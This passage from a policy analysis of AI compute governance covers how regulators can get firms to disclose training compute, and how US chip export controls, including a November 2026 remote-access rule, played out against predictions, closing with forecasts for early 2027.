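A rough figure is also enough if every plausible value leads to the same prediction. Suppose an outside analyst thinks a developer trained a model on 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips for 60 to 120 days, at 30% to 50% of their peak speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Multiplying the lowest figures together gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and multiplying the highest gives 2.1 × 10^26. The highest estimate is 13 times the lowest, but both are above the European threshold of 10^25. The analyst can predict that the developer will have to notify the European Commission without knowing how much compute it used. If the threshold were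 10^26, the analyst could not tell from the same estimate whether the developer had crossed it.

Officials can also choose a rule that depends less on the information a firm withholds. Guo and Shmaya (2025) revisit Baron and Myerson's problem for a regulator that wants a policy to work "fairly well" in all circumstances. An agency that knew only that a chipmaker needed between 20 and 80 days could allow 50 and be wrong by at most 30. That error may be acceptable for a paperwork deadline, but probably not if a month's delay would let a company ship all the chips the rule is meant to stop.

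Before trying to uncover a secret, an analyst can therefore run the model with the lowest and highest plausible values. In the five-actor example, the developer's position affects the median most, so officials with the time or legal authority to verify only one actor's claims should verify the developer's.

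## Writing rules that make firms reveal information

An agency can write its rule so that firms' choices reveal some of the facts missing from the map. It will probably never know a chipmaker's costs as well as the chipmaker does, but it can decide what happens to a firm that proves a claim, stays silent, or picks one way of complying over another. If it still can't learn enough, it can choose a rule that would work tolerably well whatever the firms want.

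### Why a firm might reveal bad news

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined someone selling apples in a closed box that holds up to 100. The seller can leave the box unlabelled or state a minimum, such as "at least six apples", but can't lie. Buyers who read "at least six" conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". They conclude that an unlabelled box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

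Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, applied similar reasoning to any interested party trying to persuade a decision-maker, with a regulated firm and its regulator as an example. The regulator's best strategy is "extreme skepticism", which means assuming that any fact a firm withholds is very unfavourable to it.

Suppose three developers have finished training runs of 1, 4 and 10 × 10^25 FLOP. An agency knows the three figures but not which developer each belongs to. It plans 10 days of inspection for every 10^25 FLOP it expects to find, and each developer wants as few days as possible. If all three stay silent, the agency expects the average and inspects each for 50 days. The smallest developer can cut this to 10 days by proving its figure, so it does. The other two now average 7 × 10^25 FLOP and face 70 days each, so the middle developer proves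 its figure to get 40. Only the largest is left, and it gets 100 days whether or not it discloses.

### Why unravelling often fails for compute

The argument assumes that firms can't lie and that the agency can check their claims for free. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the EU, American and British approaches have all relied on compute figures reported by developers and have had no independent technical way to verify them. A finished training run leaves bills and logs, but a plan for next year is much harder to prove because the developer can change it the day after showing it to the agency.

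Disclosure also has to be harmless to the firm, but compute figures can help its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute as an example of information too commercially sensitive to publish. Suppose that proving its figure would harm each developer as much as 35 days of inspection. The smallest developer would still prove its figure, because doing so would save it 40 days of inspection. The middle one would save only 30, so it would stay silent, and the agency would inspect it and the largest developer for 70 days each.

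However, if the agency treated every silent developer as the largest, the middle one would face 100 days for staying silent, and would prove its figure to save 60 days. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows more generally that full disclosure and partial withholding can both be stable outcomes of the same situation. The paper's method of choosing between such outcomes favours the one in which silence is judged most leniently. An agency could try to force full disclosure instead by writing the worst-case assumption into its rule, as BIS partly did when it told exporters to treat a data centre's refusal to answer questions as a warning sign. The agency would then have to apply the assumption even to firms it suspected were harmless.

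Bertomeu and colleagues also show that a cost of disclosure doesn't always lead some firms to withhold, contrary to a common belief. If the worst cases are bad enough, staying silent harms firms more than disclosing does. In the example, if the largest run were 100 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 10 × 10^25, the two silent developers would face 520 days each, and the middle one would choose to disclose despite the harm.

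Unravelling can also fail when the agency doesn't know whether the firm has the information, as *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* explains. Suppose the three figures are plans for next year, disclosure is free again, and half of all developers have no plan yet but can't prove it. The agency expects an undecided developer to use the average, 5 × 10^25. Developers planning the two smaller runs disclose them, so the silent ones are either undecided or planning the largest run. The agency therefore estimates 6.25 × 10^25 for a silent developer, and a developer planning the largest run gets about 63 days of inspection instead of 100.

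Milgrom's result also requires that the regulator can tell when information is missing. A buyer can see that there is one box of apples, but an agency may not know that a developer carried out a second training run abroad. The apple seller also faces buyers who all prefer more apples, whereas a developer may want to look small to a regulator and large to its investors.

Unravelling is often incomplete. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) gives the example of food labels, where makers of healthy products tend to disclose voluntarily but makers of unhealthy ones often don't. It adds that AI companies can choose which results to include when they publish descriptions of their models. Wan and colleagues found secrecy about training compute, which fits this pattern.

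A firm may also stay silent because disclosure is expensive, even if it has no bad news to hide. Bertomeu and colleagues found that many of the profit forecasts managers chose to publish were worse than expected. Older models rule out such forecasts because they assume that every firm faces the same known disclosure cost. The data fit better if disclosure costs vary a lot between firms and outsiders can't observe them. An agency that assumed the worst about every silent developer would therefore punish some that stayed silent only because disclosure was unusually expensive for them.

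When a firm can't prove its quality, Grossman suggests a warranty. A buyer can't easily verify how well a manufacturer built a car but can easily see whether it breaks down. A cloud company could similarly agree to pay $10 million if officials later found a barred customer using its chips. If a company that vetted customers carefully had a 2% chance of having to pay and a careless one had a 20% chance, the promise would cost them an average of $200,000 and $2 million respectively. Willingness to sign would therefore be evidence of careful vetting, provided officials had a decent chance of finding the barred customer.

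### A menu of reporting options

An agency can also learn about firms' costs by letting them choose how to comply. The contracts for customer checks did this with payments, but a choice between two burdens can work too. Suppose two developers may each either send the agency automatic monthly reports from their computer logs, or submit one estimate a year and pay for an outside audit. One developer has a single modern cluster, and the other rents chips from five cloud companies.

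| Yearly cost | Monthly reports | Estimate and audit |
|---|---|---|
| Developer with one cluster | $0.2m | $0.8m |
| Developer using five cloud companies | $1.5m | $0.8m |

The first developer chooses the reports and the second chooses the audit, so they spend $1 million in total. They would spend $1.7 million if the agency required monthly reports from both, and $1.6 million if it required audits from both. The agency also learns that monthly reporting costs the first developer less than $0.8 million and the second more, and neither has a reason to lie about it. This helps in scoring the developers' positions on a stricter reporting rule, but reveals little about what else they want.

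The options have to be about equally hard to cheat. Suppose a third developer, with the same costs as the first, wants to hide a training run. The fine is $5 million, and the monthly reports would expose the run 90% of the time but the audit only 50%. Counting the fine, the reports would cost the developer $4.7 million on average and the audit $3.3 million. It would choose the audit, and the agency could easily mistake it for a developer with awkward computer systems. If the audit were as likely as the reports to expose the run, the third developer would gain nothing by choosing it.

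Firms may also choose strategically if they expect the agency to use what they reveal against them. The first developer could pay an extra $0.6 million a year for the audit to hide how cheaply it could report monthly, since the agency might otherwise write a stricter rule. The agency could reduce this incentive by promising to keep the menu unchanged for several years, but then it couldn't use what it learned during that time.

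### Reports, inspectors and meters

The agency can combine such a menu with other sources of information. The table shows each source's legal status in late 2026 and what it can add to a stakeholder map.

| Source | Mainly reveals | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reports | Power | In force in the EU |
| Independent audits | Power, and whether reports are true | Voluntary pledge in the US |
| Cloud companies' customer checks | Power | In force for some data centres, through US chip exporters |
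| Whistleblower protection | Objective and commitment | In force in California |
| Embedded evaluators | Objective | Voluntary, under way at two companies |
| Hardware measurement | Power | Power meters in use, on-chip meters only proposed |

A reporting requirement is the simplest such rule. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will, so the Commission should hear about some training runs before they finish. The notice shows what the developer is able to do, but not how hard it would fight a lower threshold.

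An audit makes a false report riskier, since the auditor can compare the developer's figure with its electricity bills and cloud invoices. Six American technology companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that encourages the use of independent auditors or evaluators, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says this oversight is voluntary. It also notes that Anthropic chose and pays Accenture as an evaluator, and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

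Cloud companies' billing records already contain much of what an agency would want, such as the number and type of chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari considers these records usable now, but each company sees only its own customers. A developer that split a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud companies would stay below 10^25 at each. A 2023 US executive order called for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. The record-keeping duty in the November 2026 remote-access rule captures similar information indirectly, through chip exporters.

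None of these sources reveals much about a firm's intentions. Employees may know whether the chief executive plans to move the firm abroad or only wants officials to think so. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects staff responsible for managing serious AI risks when they report certain dangers or violations of the law. Disclosing a lobbying strategy would rarely qualify for protection, so the law is more useful for exposing false safety reports than for learning at what point a firm would concede.

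The line between whistleblowing and leaking can also be disputed. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026 for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to talk.

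*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as well as on the model, and that tests of a finished model can't reveal these. An analyst would learn far more about a company's objectives by watching it decide whether to delay a training run after a bad safety result than by reading its published principles.

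In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic may request removals only for certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of a model's design, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

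A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the groups get source code, training data and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working at OpenAI for four months, with the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. The evaluators are there to study models and safeguards, so an agency that wanted compute figures or compliance costs would have to get the companies to agree to share those too.

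Hardware measurement requires the least cooperation. A large training run draws a lot of power for weeks, and data centres already meter their electricity. But a climate simulation can draw power in much the same way, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software that also measures network traffic and chip use has identified AI training with 95% accuracy. If one job in 50 were AI training, and the software misclassified 5% of training jobs and 5% of other jobs, 72% of the jobs it flagged would not be AI training. It might be less accurate when a developer tries to disguise its work, but nobody has systematically tested this.

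Meters on the chips could count operations directly. One proposal would build as many as 10,000 small security circuits into each chip, which would use up an authorised allowance as the chip ran. The circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100's transistors. The H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and a determined owner could probably tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread, so an agency writing a rule now can't depend on them.

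### Testing a rule against many maps

Even with all these sources, an agency may not know which of several stakeholder maps is right. It can then use *robust decision-making*, a method developed at RAND, an American research organisation. The analyst writes down many plausible maps, tests each candidate rule against all of them, and looks for the conditions in which a promising rule fails. The analyst then revises the rule or finds out whether those conditions hold.

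In the five-actor example, suppose the agency is unsure whether the developer's position is 10 or 40, whether the developer's commitment is 0.4 or 0.9, and whether the executive's commitment is 0.5 or 0.9. Combining these possibilities gives eight maps. The weighted median is 60 in six of them, 40 in one and 10 in one. The original forecast of 40 looks fragile, but this doesn't mean that 60 has a 75% chance of being the weighted median, because some maps may be much more likely than others.

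In both exceptions, the developer's commitment is 0.9 and the executive's is only 0.5. An agency that wants a rule at 60 therefore doesn't need to know the developer's position if it can get the executive to make the rule a priority. That may be easier than discovering what the developer secretly wants.

The agency can also compare different kinds of rule. The next table, also invented, shows how much of its aim the agency would achieve, from 0 to 100, if a given description of the firms were true.

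| Rule | Firms are honest | Firms hide runs | Firms sue | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked reports | 80 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
| Licences | 90 | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Reports checked against cloud records | 75 | 55 | 60 | 55 |

If the agency were 80% sure that firms were honest and divided the remaining 20% equally among the other possibilities, licences would have the best average score, 79, compared with 71.5 for checked reports. But if firms sued, licences would achieve almost nothing. Checked reports are never the best rule when firms behave as expected, but they are at most 15 points worse than whichever rule would have been best, while licences can be up to 60 points worse.

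How much the agency trusts its map determines whether this protection is worth the lower average. Licences have a higher average than checked reports only if the agency is more than 60% sure that firms are honest. The track record of forecasts of firms' responses suggests that agencies should hesitate to claim much more than 60% confidence.

The obvious weakness of this method is that the analyst chooses the maps. Adding one in which every developer moves abroad overnight could make any rule look terrible, and leaving out litigation would make licences look safe. The method can't remove this judgement, but it does require the analyst to list the maps, so a chipmaker or a campaign group can argue that one is absurd or that another is missing. A sensible agency would keep an inconvenient map unless good evidence contradicted it.

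### Objections to disclosure rules

Firms' most common objection to disclosure is that it would expose trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues also list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the risks of governing compute. An agency can reduce this risk by collecting figures in confidence and asking only for the detail it needs to apply the rule. For example, an agency applying a threshold of 10^25 FLOP may only need to know that a run used between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But confidential figures don't help outside analysts, and officials who have seen them may later work for a competitor.

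Privacy matters more for customer checks and monitoring, because cloud companies also serve hospitals, law firms and journalists. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, cloud companies would count each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing. This would also address much of the complaint about cost, since a fixed reporting expense that is minor for a large developer could ruin a start-up.

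False reports are a harder problem, because a developer willing to break a threshold may be willing to lie about it. Suppose hiding a run is worth $20 million to a developer. If the agency would catch it one time in ten, the fine has to exceed $200 million to deter it. If checking reports against cloud companies' records raised the chance to one in two, a fine just above $40 million would be enough. A smaller fine is also easier to defend in court. But a developer that owns its data centres has no cloud company whose records the agency could check, so for the largest developers the agency would have to use auditors or electricity records.

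Finally, firms will lobby over the disclosure rule. They may seek a definition of training compute that leaves out their own most expensive work, or support costly reports that would hurt smaller rivals. But a developer that doesn't lobby against the fines and spends heavily to exclude one type of training has probably shown the agency where its compute is going. The agency can use this information only if it decides what firms must disclose. With voluntary evaluations, as Tom's Guide notes, the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see and what the public learns.

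## Chip export controls, 2022 to 2026: predicted and actual responses

The US has changed its controls on AI chips repeatedly since October 2022, and officials, companies and analysts have usually predicted the results publicly. Most of these forecasts had no deadline, and very few included a number. They are still useful for testing stakeholder maps because each one depended on a belief about what some actor wanted, what it could do or how long it would keep to its position.

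### Redesigned chips

The controls of October 2022 restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. In August, officials had told Nvidia that its A100 and H100 chips would need licences for China. Nvidia then warned investors that about $400 million of that quarter's sales were at risk if customers didn't want its alternative products or if licences came too late. The alternative products turned out to matter most. By November, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with slower connections to other chips, and the H800 followed. The October rule covered only chips that were both fast and well connected, so slowing the connections was enough to avoid it.

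Nvidia's desire to keep its Chinese customers was well known, but BIS seems to have underestimated the company's power, particularly how quickly it could change a single feature that the rule measured.

In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection-speed criterion with performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. BIS also created a "gray zone" of weaker chips that exporters had to tell it about in advance, and extended its licence requirements to 43 countries to stop shipments through third parties. Nvidia responded with the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just below one of the new limits, 2,400, but it had more memory than the H100, which made it good at running trained models. BIS had correctly expected Nvidia to design another chip for China, but its performance measures didn't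 account for the memory that made the H20 attractive.

One forecast about the government did well. In 2023, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* cited press reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would update the controls at least once a year. BIS revised and clarified them in spring 2024 and added new ones in December 2024 and January 2025.

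Forecasts about allied governments, such as the commenters' warning to BIS about alienating them, were less accurate. Japan and the Netherlands, which have the most power over chipmaking equipment after the United States, adopted their own restrictions in 2023, and Mondaq describes BIS's new equipment rules as an apparent attempt to match those restrictions. The allies were probably annoyed by the method, but their annoyance was a poor indicator of their objectives.

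Beijing restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. China dominates the supply of both, a source of power that a map of chip buyers would leave out. Beijing announced export licence requirements for the metals in July 2023, then banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Chinese companies also replaced some of what they could no longer buy. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made in China. Gina Raimondo, then the US Commerce Secretary, said she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. She and those who called the controls a failure were partly talking about different things, because making enough chips to train large models takes more industrial capability than making one.

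### The rule that nobody enforced

The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 capped the computing power companies could sell to most countries and exempted 18 allies. In Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025), Raimondo predicts the rule will help build a trusted network of AI suppliers and users around the world. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* quotes Nvidia's warning that the rule "threatens to derail innovation and economic growth worldwide". An Oracle executive said the rule would make the United States lose its technological leadership. The European Commission complained that the rule restricted sales to some EU countries but not others.

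Nobody can check these predictions, because they all assumed that the AI Diffusion Rule would be enforced. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS had given up on enforcement by then.

The mistake was to treat the American government as one actor with a steady commitment. Officials wrote the rule in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, and their successors had no reason to defend it. The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025) reported at the time that Donald Trump's administration would decide whether and how to apply the rule. The 120-day comment period was unusually long to give the new officials time to settle in and make changes. Nvidia seems to have expected this too and aimed its statement at the incoming administration, crediting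 Trump with America's success in AI.

In March 2026 the administration withdrew another draft chip rule without publishing it. No company had to obey the draft, so it is little evidence of how chipmakers respond to rules. Eight months later, the Treasury and the National Security Council pushed through a rule that applied to data centres worldwide, even though the withdrawal had looked like further evidence that Washington had lost interest in broad controls. Averaging the commitment of every American agency would have hidden the few that were strongly committed.

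### Permission to sell

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that even the H20 would need a licence, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts it could no longer use. In July, after lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, officials said they would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from these sales. Anyone who forecast in April that Nvidia would lose the Chinese market for good would have been right about the government's position but would have overestimated how long the government would hold it under pressure.

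Nvidia also misjudged Chinese demand. It told investors in August that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical problems eased, but it sold about $50 million. China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks, and officials had discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. Nvidia's forecast was conditional, and the condition wasn't met, but much of the American debate had assumed that Washington was the only obstacle and that China would take whatever it could get. Beijing apparently wanted customers for its own chipmakers as well as computing power.

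The outcome for the H200 has been similar so far. Trump decided to allow exports of this faster chip on 8 December 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO amid affair scandal and spy allegations*. Supporters argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reports that nearly a year later, Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumed no sales of data-centre chips to China.

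Chinese companies still seem to want the chips. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, a disclosure by the US House of Representatives in November 2026 showed that ByteDance and Alibaba had applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned every application without acting on it. So the president's permission was a poor guide to what Commerce would process. Chinese firms' demand for chips elsewhere was also hard to judge from weak sales inside China.

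### How much compute China rents

Chinese firms could also rent chips abroad. In May 2025 BIS warned exporters to treat supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of military use. A map that measured a Chinese developer's power by the chips it owned would have made another error, because it would have left out the chips the developer could afford to rent.

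ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that rented chips abroad made up more than a third of China's AI compute. Using a new model in November, it put the share at roughly a fifth. The lower estimate doesn't mean that Chinese firms were renting less. By ChinaTalk's count, data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added capacity equal to about 700,000 H100s between January and October, and their tenants are probably Chinese.

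The one-fifth figure also covers all of China's AI compute, but training the most advanced models requires large clusters. Rented chips tend to sit in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. Counting only clusters suitable for training these models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100s, though it calls these figures illustrative. A separate analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that developers trained six leading Chinese models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled.

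If the United States stopped half of this renting, China would lose 17% of its AI compute on the April estimate and 10% on the November one. On the lower estimate, Washington has less power over the Chinese AI industry as a whole, and Beijing has somewhat less reason to retaliate. For a laboratory training a frontier model, the loss would still average around 17%. The revision is therefore a good reason to split "Chinese firms" into at least two entries. A company that answers customers' questions with an existing model might manage with domestic chips, while one planning a very large training run has much more reason to fight for access to compute abroad.

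Three data centres in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. This gives the Malaysian government more power over the outcome than its own chip industry would suggest.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its rule on rented compute on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to data centres outside the United States, and to customers with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre exceeds or will exceed the limit. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s, though some reports say 750. The Diffusion Rule had let buyers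 order about 1,700 such chips without a licence.

Splitting the chips among several sites doesn't avoid the limit if the sites work together, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. A data centre that already exceeded the limit needs a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to keep serving those customers.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence unless they involve only preapproved companies. In the five countries, buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports monthly to BIS, but WilmerHale notes that the limit on Chinese customers still applies to these buyers' data centres.

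Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that exporters must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are Chinese. If the data centre can't or won't answer and the exporter doesn't resolve this warning sign, BIS presumes that the exporter knew the chips were for a restricted use. The exporter therefore bears much of the legal risk. A data centre that refuses to answer because it promised its customers privacy will look the same as one hiding a Chinese laboratory.

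The questions may also have to cover the clients of the data centre's customers. Holland & Knight notes that the rule can apply when a non-Chinese customer uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or supplies a model to such a company.

Chip factories face tighter checks as well. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had added procedures, in response to public requests, to help factories comply with the controls. The new rule closes what ChinaTalk describes as a resulting loophole that let factories clear advanced chips for Chinese designers without a licence. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some designers in countries friendly to the United States, notably Israel, because they can't qualify for automatic authorisation.

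The largest gap may be an exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. DayOne, which runs the two biggest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk says this customer is probably ByteDance. If BIS accepted that most of the chips this customer uses only rank videos, the rule would restrict far less than it appears to. ChinaTalk also says that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States, but that BIS will probably clarify this.

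### The first two weeks

Nvidia began adjusting before the rule came out. UA.News' *Nvidia restricts chip sales over China leasing*, citing CNBC, reports that the company was refusing to sell to customers that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. It had also warned buyers about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would strengthen the government's power over cloud services. The House had passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate hadn't. In early November, Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials expressed concern. Forecasters who looked for responses only after the rule came out would have missed these.

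Sellers then went further than the rule required. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) describes a CNBC report that they were refusing to supply "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, if any of the capacity went to Chinese firms. Under Nvidia's earlier policy, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could have rented 50,000 of them to Chinese customers. The new rule would let it rent about 760 without a licence, and the sellers would allow none.

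A payoff model in which sellers made as many sales as the law allowed would have predicted 760. The most likely explanation for the actual figure of zero is that checking whether a customer uses 700 chips or 800, directly or through someone else, costs more than the business is worth, and a mistake could bring an investigation. If so, the model would have been wrong about the sellers' objectives, because in the weeks after a new rule they may want to avoid legal trouble even more than they want revenue.

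Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* cites a *Financial Times* report that Nvidia had also temporarily stopped its partners from shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. Rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chips fell by about 7% in a month as cloud companies in Asia looked for American customers instead. ChinaTalk reports that the chipmakers TSMC and Samsung had begun to pause deliveries to several Chinese companies. All this happened before BIS had punished anyone under the new rule.

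Beijing's commerce ministry responded within a day, promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). This was stronger than its June response to an earlier tightening, which contained no such threat as quoted in Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). But the threat may have been partly a bargaining move, since it was conditional and came days before a meeting between Trump and Xi Jinping, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*. ChinaTalk suggests that Xi might not mind the rule, which fits the position of Beijing's agent in the 13-actor simulation.

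### Nvidia's change of leadership, and back

Nvidia lost its chief executive, Jensen Huang, for 11 days, beginning in the week before the rule. Reports based on the Associated Press and Reuters agree on the sequence. Huang resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials suspect her of working for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. On 17 November the board's chairman indicated that the board didn't intend to bring Huang back. It reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*.

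The affair probably matters less to a stakeholder map than what it revealed about the actors' power. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* quotes Trump as saying that the board "decided to do what we wanted them to do". If Trump will spend that much effort on one company's management, he might also listen to its complaints about export rules. He also has leverage over the company and may expect favours in return.

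Some of the changes at Nvidia outlasted the crisis. While Huang was away, its board set up a committee on national security and export controls, and the company plans to appoint a chief compliance officer. Both changes could make Nvidia more cautious about customers in Southeast Asia. When Huang returned, several congressional inquiries were under way, as was a Justice Department investigation of Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist the same day. Nobody has yet published proof of how many chips, if any, Megaspeed diverted to China.

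There is no good evidence that Nvidia's objectives changed. Huang had pushed for more exports to China, and the company presumably still wants them. But it can afford to wait, since it reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in the quarter to October, 110% more than a year earlier. The new rule could still cost it money, because the assumption of no sales to China doesn't cover the chips it sells to data centres in Malaysia.

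### A map of the main actors

The table treats Treasury and Commerce separately because the rule makes little sense as the work of a single actor. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* cites a Politico report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed the rule through, although Commerce published it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like Huang, had favoured looser limits on sales to China. His department must now decide on licences case by case, with no published criteria for the data centres.

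| Actor | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Limited sales to data centres with mostly Chinese customers before the rule | Wants a narrower rule, but will lobby instead of suing |
| Chip sellers | Refuse data centres with any Chinese renters | Will relax once they know how BIS enforces the rule |
| Johor data centres | Hold most of the tracked overseas compute linked to Chinese tenants | Highly committed, because replacing such large tenants would be hard |
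| ByteDance | Applied, with Alibaba, for over a million chips abroad | Will try licences and exemptions before giving up rented chips |
| Beijing | Threatened countermeasures if Washington persists | Cares more about its own chipmakers and relations with Trump than about rented chips |
| Malaysia | Plans to make data centres disclose chip imports and power use | Wants to keep the investment and avoid American penalties |
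| Treasury and National Security Council | Wrote the rule and directed its release | Highly committed, but depend on Commerce to enforce it |
| Commerce | Decides on licences | Less committed, and probably slow |
| Trump | Pressed for Huang's return | Might trade enforcement for a deal with Xi or a stronger stock market |

Congress could become more important in January, when Democrats take the seats they gained in the midterm elections. Senate Democrats have promised to use their power to investigate the administration and Nvidia. The Remote Access Security Act will have to be reintroduced if the Senate doesn't pass it before the current Congress ends. Until a version becomes law, BIS's authority for the rule will remain open to challenge.

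Malaysia's position also depends on pressure from Washington. The Vanguard USA reports that Commerce may impose import restrictions, among other measures, on countries that tolerate evasion. The disclosure plan was public before BIS released the rule, so the plan can't simply be a reaction to the rule.

### How much the rule depends on Commerce

ChinaTalk measures the rule's effect by how much later China's supply of frontier compute reaches a given level than it would have without the rule. In its model, the rule delays China by a little over a month by the end of 2028 for every 10 percentage points of rented compute it stops in practice. The share stopped depends on how much rented compute the rule covers, how many licences BIS approves and how much leaks through intermediaries.

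A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much the result depends on the last two. If the rule covers 95% of rented compute, BIS approves none of it and 10% of the rest leaks, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.9, or about 86%, of that compute and delays China by roughly nine months. If BIS approves 70% and half of the rest leaks, the rule stops 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 14%, and the delay is about six weeks. The rule's text is the same in both cases, so Commerce's commitment is probably the most valuable score on the map to get right, and the 2025 reversals suggest it could change quickly.

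### Predictions for January and February 2027

Comments on the rule close on 19 January 2027, and the 90 days end on 17 February. The predictions below follow from the map. Their probabilities are rough judgements based on the record since 2022, not on a formal model.

| Prediction | Probability | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia doesn't sue over the rule | 95% | Nvidia files a lawsuit by 17 February |
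| Nvidia, or a trade association it belongs to, asks BIS to narrow the rule | 85% | No such comment appears in the public file for the 19 January deadline |
| Sellers still refuse data centres with any Chinese renters | 65% | Reliable reports by 19 January that they are supplying such sites up to the legal limit |
| Most of the large Johor sites have no licence to keep serving Chinese companies | 80% | BIS or the operators announce licences for at least two of the three by 17 February |
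| BIS keeps the 90-day deadline | 65% | BIS postpones it or announces that it won't enforce it |
| Beijing takes no countermeasure that it links to the rule | 60% | The commerce ministry announces one by 17 February and names the rule as the reason |

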